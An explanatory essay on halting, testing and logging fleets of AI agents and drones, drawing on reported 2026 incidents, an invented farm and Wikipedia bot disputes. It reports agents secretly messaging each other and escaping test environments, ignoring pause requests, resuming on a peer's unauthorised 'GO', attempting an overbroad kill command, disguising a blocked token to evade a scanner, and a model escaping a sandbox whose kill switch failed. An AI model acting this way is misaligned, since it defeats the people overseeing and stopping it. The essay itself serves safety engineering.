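Eyer describes the Navy's arrangement as "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts on their own judgement unless a superior objects. This is quick, but a superior who hesitates has in effect agreed, so the Gettysburg still had permission to fire throughout those five minutes.

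Agents are unreliable at stopping each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on separate cybersecurity tasks found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and got out of their test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some of what they wrote. Some agents waited when another asked them to hold, but one complained that peers blocking its queue had "ignored our pause requests". Another stopped because it doubted that its plan was authorised, then carried on when a fellow agent with no authority to give permission posted "GO". A restart order should therefore carry a signed credential from someone authorised to give it.

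A halt also has to reach every agent. If an operator sends it once to 100 agents and each has a 99 per cent chance of receiving it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will miss it. Sending it twice reduces that to about 1 per cent, if delivery failures are independent. Blocking the agents' access to their tools is safer still, because then the stop doesn't depend on their receiving or obeying a message. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, wrote in February 2026 that she could not stop an agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

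In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested stops that work from outside the agent, including a hard stop and a spending limit. Hemingway recommends a fleet-wide switch that fails closed, so agents stop if they can't confirm they may continue. But a fault in the switch then halts the whole fleet, a drawback it shares with expiring leases.

A stop command can also halt more than it should, so it should specify what it covers. An OpenAI agent stuck behind frozen processes issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the command timed out before it ran.

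On the farm, a halt after two drones came too close might go like this:

1. The farmer or any agent calls a halt for all drones over the east field.
2. The software that relays commands to the drones immediately refuses new take-offs there.
3. Each drone leaves the others' routes, lands or hovers, and confirms that it has done so. The software treats any drone that hasn't confirmed as still moving.
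4. The agents list any work they have left half done, such as an update in progress.
5. The farmer finds the cause and fixes it, then restarts one drone before the others.

One of OpenAI's mistakes was restarting its tests too soon. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared software store, OpenAI's security team opened an incident. The team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which incidentally wiped the agents' message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. Another team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not grasp its significance. Like the new watch on the Gettysburg, they lacked information that their colleagues already had.

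### Safe states

A safe state is the default action a system takes when it loses the information it needs to act safely. Designers should specify this action in advance, because "stop" means different things for different systems.

| System | Safe state | Work already under way | When stopping does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Hold fire and keep tracking | Abort a missile in flight, if possible | A real missile is approaching |
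| Drone | Hover briefly, then land or fly home by a reserved route | Leave other drones' routes first | The battery is low, or people are below |
| Database agent | Make no new changes and release any locks | Undo the unfinished change, or complete it if it can't be undone | Half the data has moved, and customers need it |
| Coding agent | Save the work on a separate copy and merge nothing | Leave the copy for someone to review | It has begun releasing new code to live servers |

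Coding agents are the easiest to stop because an unfinished private copy of the code harms nobody, so it makes sense to pause them at the first sign of trouble. Stopping a database agent requires more careful timing, because releasing its locks before undoing a half-finished change would let other agents read bad data.

Stopping a whole fleet can create a problem that stopping one machine would not. Suppose 12 drones on a farm are all ordered to land when each has three minutes of battery left, and their only pad can take one drone every 30 seconds. Only six will land on it in time. The farm needs spare landing places, or a halt that brings the drones down in order of remaining battery.

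If a ship's IFF set fails during an attack, holding all fire would leave the ship undefended. Commanders could instead keep friendly aircraft out of one sector, or require a second kind of evidence before firing on any target near a known landing route.

### Human approval and automatic stops

The captain of the Gettysburg decided to fire, but this human approval didn't help much because he depended on a crew with the same wrong picture. As with Patriot's automatic mode, a person who can only confirm what a faulty system displays adds little protection. An approver needs an independent source of information, such as a radio call to the carrier to ask whether all its jets are back.

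Workload makes the problem worse. Suppose one person approves actions for a group of agents and spends an average of 30 seconds on each request. Each agent makes six requests an hour, at random times, and does other work while it waits. With 10 agents, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 30 seconds before the person looks at a request. With 18 agents, the average wait is four and a half minutes. With 20 or more, the queue keeps growing. The person will probably start approving requests unread well before the group reaches 20 agents.

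Even a short wait can be too long. If a ship first detects a missile 24 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in 80 seconds.

Approving actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. In one of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked a long-running model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together as the program ran. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and pauses it when it detects signs of trouble. The user then decides whether to continue. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access, and has since been adjusting the system to interrupt people less often.

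This division of labour, in which software pauses and a person restarts, suits most software agents. The other documented stops of 2026 show how slow a response can be when it depends on people:

- OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test on 28 July. It stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.
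- OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs that day. By then the agents had been active outside their limits for more than a week.
- OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI resumed in stages, with smaller runs first and its largest planned run still on hold in late August.

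The companies stopped these agents for breaking out of their limits, not for damaging each other's work, so the cases are only evidence about halting a group. They also show that an automatic stop can fail. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. The kill switch did not work, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and OpenAI paused training again.

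Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how much they automate stopping. According to Nolan, Anthropic's new system blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and then alerts a person. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's August rules leave the stop to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that time, 100 agents each taking one action every 10 seconds would take 18,000 actions. OpenAI's long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

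OpenAI's rule has the right default for software, which is that work should stop if nobody can settle the question in time. Under command by negation, it would continue. Owners should choose the default separately for each system, because a coding agent can stay paused all night waiting for an answer, but a drone has to land before its battery runs out.

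## Testing the whole group and watching it in use

Each of the 12 drones that had to share one landing pad would have passed a landing test if tested alone. When a system is tested alone, the tester provides what the other systems normally would, such as prompt replies, current data and a free pad. Most same-side harm starts when one of these is missing.

Better components don't make up for this. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages between language-model agents and compared remedies on 1,408 cases. Switching to another model fixed 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of the failures, compared with 19.3 to 27.0 per cent for changing how the agents passed work to each other. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that the larger of two related models handled tool faults no better than the smaller one.

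A small disturbance can also grow as it passes through a group. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by one second. A simple team of a planner and a coder finished about 1.3 seconds late. ChatDev, in which many agents design, write and test software together, finished 59 seconds late on average, but the median was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average. Some of the delay may be due to chance, because the time agents take on the same task varies from run to run.

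### A joint test

A joint test runs the whole group at its normal load, then repeats the same work with one thing wrong. On the invented farm, it could look like this.

| Condition | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load | Run a busy day's flights, updates and orders together | Every job finishes and no drones come too close |
| Delayed messages | Hold back a change to the flight plan for 30 seconds | The maintenance agent checks the plan again before it starts an update |
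| Lost identity signal | Switch off one drone's transponder, or let an agent's credential expire halfway through a job | The others treat it as unknown, not hostile, and it can prove its identity another way |
| Duplicate commands | Send the same fertiliser order twice | The supplier's system ignores the second order |
| Stalled member | Freeze the scheduling agent until its lease on the flight plan expires, then let it carry on | The storage system rejects its late change |
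| New vendor | Add a drone from another company and repeat all the other tests | It measures height, stops and gives way as the others expect |

Many testers simulate a stalled agent by killing it. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes tests that stop agents mid-task, based on Chaos Monkey, a Netflix program that shut down the company's own servers at random. These tests are useful, but testers also need to freeze an agent and then release it, because a killed agent can't come back with an old plan the way the delayed Enactor did at AWS.

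*MA-Mesh* also combines faults, which matters because real incidents can involve several at once. The Gettysburg had a faulty IFF display and an unreliable data link at the same time, and its group had trained together too briefly to find out what the combination would do. The five abnormal conditions in the table make ten pairs. Adding the normal run and the five single faults gives 16 set-ups, which a farm can manage.

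Testers can use records of past problems to choose realistic faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* based its faults on 57,240 public discussions of problems and fixes in software that connects agents to tools. Its faults are permanent, temporary or intermittent.

Zhou and colleagues took two precautions that any joint test should include. They sent clean runs through the same test equipment as the faulty ones, so the equipment could not be the cause of any difference between them. They also checked that each fault had reached its target, and did not count runs that ended before the message they meant to disturb. This left 15,882 runs with a confirmed fault.

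Their results also show why testers should check the finished work instead of waiting for an error message. About 21 per cent of the failures gave no immediate sign, and this rose to 76 per cent among failures where part of a message went missing. For example, a message telling the spraying drone to avoid three fields still looks complete if it arrives listing only two.

### What to measure

Counting collisions alone would waste most of the information in a test, since collisions should be rare. Six measures give a fuller picture.

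| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Near misses | Drones that came closer than the planned gap, and outdated changes that only a version check stopped |
| Overwritten work | Changes that another agent erased without having read them |
| Duplicated work | Tasks that agents finished more than once |
| Blocked time | The share of working time that agents spent waiting for locks, quotas or replies |
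| Wrongful stops | Halts and refusals that hit legitimate work |
| Mission success | Jobs finished correctly and on time, judged on the combined result |

Testers should set the thresholds before the test, because afterwards they will be tempted to decide that 9 metres was not a near miss. They also need all six measures together, because a group can avoid every conflict by getting nothing done, as the Mistral agents did in the dining philosophers problem.

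*S-Bus*, the software that checks what agents have read before it saves their work, illustrates the trade-off. When 16 agents kept writing to one shared item, it corrupted no data but rejected 85.6 per cent of their attempts. A test that measured only lost updates would miss these rejections. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an agent would succeed within the default five tries only 54 per cent of the time, and would need 20 tries to reach 95 per cent. *S-Bus* warns that real conflicts come in bursts, and recommends allowing at least twice as many tries as this calculation suggests.

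### How little a clean record proves

Suppose each run has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95 per cent.

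| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

A company whose agents do 1,000 jobs a day could complete 1,000 test runs without a harmful incident and still face three such incidents every day in use. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 jobs cause harm, it would need about 300,000 clean runs. At five minutes each, those runs would take nearly three years on one test set-up, or about ten days on 100. If one run failed, the company would need about 474,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

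Testers can often do better by forcing the dangerous situation than by waiting for it. Suppose the farm's logs show that a lease expires during a write in one run out of 1,000. Testers make this happen 300 times, and the storage system rejects the late write every time. The chance of harm when a lease expires during a write is then at most about 1 per cent, so the chance per ordinary run is at most about 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. Testing this takes 300 forced runs instead of 300,000 ordinary runs, but the result covers only this hazard and depends on the logs recording its frequency correctly.

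Forcing the situation also ensures that the test exercises the safeguard. In one comparison, *S-Bus* and two established databases handled 200,880 attempted saves without any corruption. By the rule of three, that gives an upper limit of 1 in 67,000 on the corruption rate. But each agent was writing to its own item, so no conflicts arose and the safeguard never had to reject anything. *S-Bus* acknowledges this and reports a second experiment with 427,308 conflicts, none of which got through. The second result is much better evidence that the safeguard works, even though the first looks almost as impressive.

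### Why repeated runs may not be independent

Copies of one agent, given the same task in the same test environment, tend to succeed or fail together. If testers run 50 scenarios 20 times each, they have 1,000 runs, but perhaps not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. A standard correction for *N* runs in groups of *m* is

effective runs = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario. It is 0 if the repeats are independent and 1 if they always turn out the same. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 95, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 to about 3 per cent. With ρ = 1 they are worth 50, and the limit is about 6 per cent. A clean record gives no way to estimate ρ, because every result is the same.

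*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* classified 16 common ways of connecting agents by whether one agent could act on data that another was changing. In tests with three families of language model, this fault occurred in all 20 runs of every vulnerable design and in none of the 20 runs of any safe design. In this extreme case, the design determined the outcome, so the last 19 runs of each set added almost no information.

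Using several models therefore helps less than it seems to. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, changing the model fixed so few failures because the models mostly failed on the same cases. Testers will probably learn more by varying the tasks, the agents' starting order, the length of delays and how the agents are connected.

### What machine-checked proofs add

A test covers only some of the possible runs, while a proof covers every run that fits its assumptions. In a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies each step. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, has applied machine-checked proofs to groups of agents in *S-Bus* and *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*.

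The property proved for *S-Bus* is that it refuses to save an agent's work if any other item in the agent's recorded reads has changed since. The evidence comes in layers:

- A model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps, explored 20.8 million states of a model with three agents and three shared items. It explored another 2.8 million for a reduced model with four agents. It found no violations.
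- A separate proof covers any number of agents. It rests on one unproved assumption, a basic fact about mathematical functions.
- Only tests connect these results to the working program. A programming slip could break the guarantee without contradicting the proof.

An agent may rely on something it fetched many steps earlier, so *S-Bus* keeps its record of reads for the whole session. The record contained 99.8 per cent of the items that agents reported using. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a human checker in a related experiment judged about half of such reports wrong.

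In the main experiment on stale data, four agents planned a data system. Each wrote one part and read the other three. With the software's check for outdated versions turned off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another part, compared with none of 638 with it on. When the check was on, the software rejected about 15 saves per session, and the agents read the new versions and tried again.

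The check did harm when four agents wrote to one shared document, such as an investment plan. With the check on, the final document contradicted itself in all 90 sessions. With it off, 77 of 90 did. The check had preserved every agent's contribution, including one that set the share of equities at 65 per cent and another that set it at 60. When each agent had its own document, the combined result was coherent in all 600 sessions, with or without the check. (A language model judged coherence, and nobody compared its verdicts with a person's.)

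A proof that no update gets lost does not show that the combined plan makes sense. On the farm, one agent could add "spray the east field at 9:00" while another adds "keep the east field clear until noon". A system that never loses an update would keep both. The farm also needs a rule that rejects the combination, or an arbiter to choose between the two.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* proves something different, namely that a program can recognise timing faults in a log. It defines four:

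- An agent's work rests on a stale read.
- An agent plans to use a tool that someone removes before it acts.
- An agent's work survives although it depended on another agent's work that was later cancelled.
- An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended.

The computer checked 274 proof steps for the detectors and the matching safeguards. For three of the faults, the proofs show that the detector flags every case that fits the definition and nothing else. For cancelled work, an ordinary log lacks some of the information the detector needs, so it also flags some harmless cases. The proofs rely on a few stated assumptions, including that the locks in the underlying software work.

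These proofs about the detectors apply to logs of any length. The examples showing that each fault can happen use at most two agents, two items and four operations. That is enough to show a fault is possible, because adding idle agents would not remove it, but examples this small would not be enough to show that a large system is safe.

The paper then ran the detector on 600 sessions of real agents in ordinary team designs. The detector found stale data in 90 of the 100 sessions that used a shared workspace and in none of the other 500. It also found none in 600 traces from MAST, the public collection of agent failures, which puts the upper limit on the rate there at about 0.6 per cent by the paper's slightly stricter formula. But few of those traces had agents reading and then changing the same data. Timing faults do occur in working software. Using the project's own test, the paper reproduced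 a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

### The Wikipedia bot dispute

Some interactions appear only after years of use. Wikipedia has the longest public record of software agents working on shared data. Volunteers run its bots separately, but every approved bot is meant to improve the same encyclopedia, so clashes between them closely resemble same-side harm.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They measured disagreement by counting reverts, in which one editor undoes another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the ten years, while each person reverted other people an average of 3 times. Some of these exchanges went on for years. They concluded that well-meaning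 bots could end up in "continuous disagreement".

The researchers also gave reasons for caution. Bots made far more edits than people, but a smaller share of bots' edits were reverts. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and the researchers believed it had ended after 2013, when Wikipedia moved those links to a central database.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replied that most of these reverts were not disagreements. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven languages up to 2016. Of the 561,936 in articles, about 94 per cent were not reverted in return. Real conflict accounted for at most 4 per cent, and probably about 0.5 per cent.

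Many of the rest came from people renaming pages. Suppose an old title, A, redirects readers to an article called B. Someone renames the article to C, so a bot changes A to point directly to C. Months later, someone changes the name back to B, and another bot points A to B again. This counts as a revert because it restores the earlier version exactly, but both bots worked as intended. In March 2013, one bot, Addbot, reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in three weeks. It was removing old language links that the central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's bot reviewers had approved the work.

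Geiger and Halfaker were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and both had worked for the foundation that runs it. They had some stake in defending Wikipedia's bots, but they also knew what the edits meant, and they published their data and samples for others to check. Their account is more convincing because it explains what the bots were doing.

Some Wikipedia bots did have real fights. Mathbot kept writing links in a long form that FrescoBot kept shortening, and the two reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, Cyberbot II deleted them again, and the pair made 396 reverts on 15 pages. Each bot had been reviewed separately and approved for its task, and the developers agreed about what the bots should do, but this did not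 prevent the clash.

### Telling harm from routine overlap

Geiger and Halfaker could not separate the fights from the routine work using numbers alone. They first looked for pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page, within 180 days of the original edit. That cut the 561,936 reverts to about 30,600, but roughly 90 per cent of those were still routine. To sort them, they used more than 60 patterns in the notes that bots leave with each edit, then checked random samples by hand.

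The notes can also be misleading. While Cyberbot II was deleting references, its notes still read "Rescuing 1 sources", because a note records what the programmer intended the bot to do. An owner who checks agents' logs therefore needs several kinds of evidence.

| Question | Suggests harm | Suggests routine work |
|---|---|---|
| How soon did one agent undo the other's change? | Minutes or days | Months or years |
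| Did they do it again on the same object? | Back and forth | Once |
| What changed in between? | Nothing | A person made a new decision, or a time limit expired |
| What state did the object end up in? | Damaged, or still alternating | The state the owner wanted |

None of these questions is enough on its own. FrescoBot returned only every month or two, so its conflict with Mathbot was slow. Other bots add a notice when a page is locked and remove it when the lock expires, and this can continue for years without harm.

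An owner can also replay a decision made on stale data to see whether fresh data changes it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* replayed cases in which an agent had read an empty entry shortly before another agent filled it, this time with the entry filled in. A reviewing agent changed its decision in all 43 cases, because it had originally assessed a document that was not there yet. An engineering agent changed its decision in 18 of 33 cases. An editing agent, which did not need the entry to write its text, changed none of its 100 decisions. A language model judged whether the answers differed in substance, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences between the agents are large. An alarm for every stale read would have interrupted the editing agent 100 times unnecessarily.

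### What an incident record must hold

None of these checks is possible if the logs contain only the agents' messages and final results. An investigator reconstructing an incident needs to know what each agent had read and in what order the changes took effect.

| What to record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The run, the individual copy of the agent, its software version and its principal | Which of several identical agents acted, and for whom |
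| Each message's number, sender, receiver, and times of sending and receipt | Lost, late and duplicate messages |
| Each item read, with its version and value | Decisions based on stale data |
| Each change, with the old and new values and versions | Overwritten work, and how to restore it |
| When the agent requested each action and when it took effect | Actions that happened in the wrong order |
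| The agent's locks, permissions and available tools at the time | Whether it was still entitled to act |
| The earlier actions it relied on, and any later cancellation | Work that should have been undone too |
| Stops, refusals and approvals, with the person or program responsible | Safeguards that failed or stopped the wrong agent |
| Any fault that testers introduced | Whether the incident was real or a test |

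The tracing tool built by Seyedghorban and colleagues records many of these, including message numbers and a mark on every deliberate fault. It also stores a fingerprint of each message, a short code calculated from the text. Matching fingerprints show that a message arrived unchanged, but an investigator can't recover the text from a fingerprint. The tool's main fields leave out the versions of the data that agents read and changed. The detectors in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* show that these versions are essential.

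Timestamps alone are not enough, because clocks differ. Suppose the farm's scheduling agent has a clock that is 10 seconds slow, and the log contains these entries after a drone restarts in the air.

| Time in the log | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:59:58 | The scheduling agent saves version 8 of the flight plan, which brings a flight forward |
| 09:00:05 | The maintenance agent reads version 7 |
| 09:00:20 | The maintenance agent orders an update |

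The farmer can tell from the version numbers that the maintenance agent never saw the new plan, so the farm needs a version check. Without the numbers, the agent would seem to have read the plan and ignored it, and the farmer might spend a day rewriting the agent's instructions.
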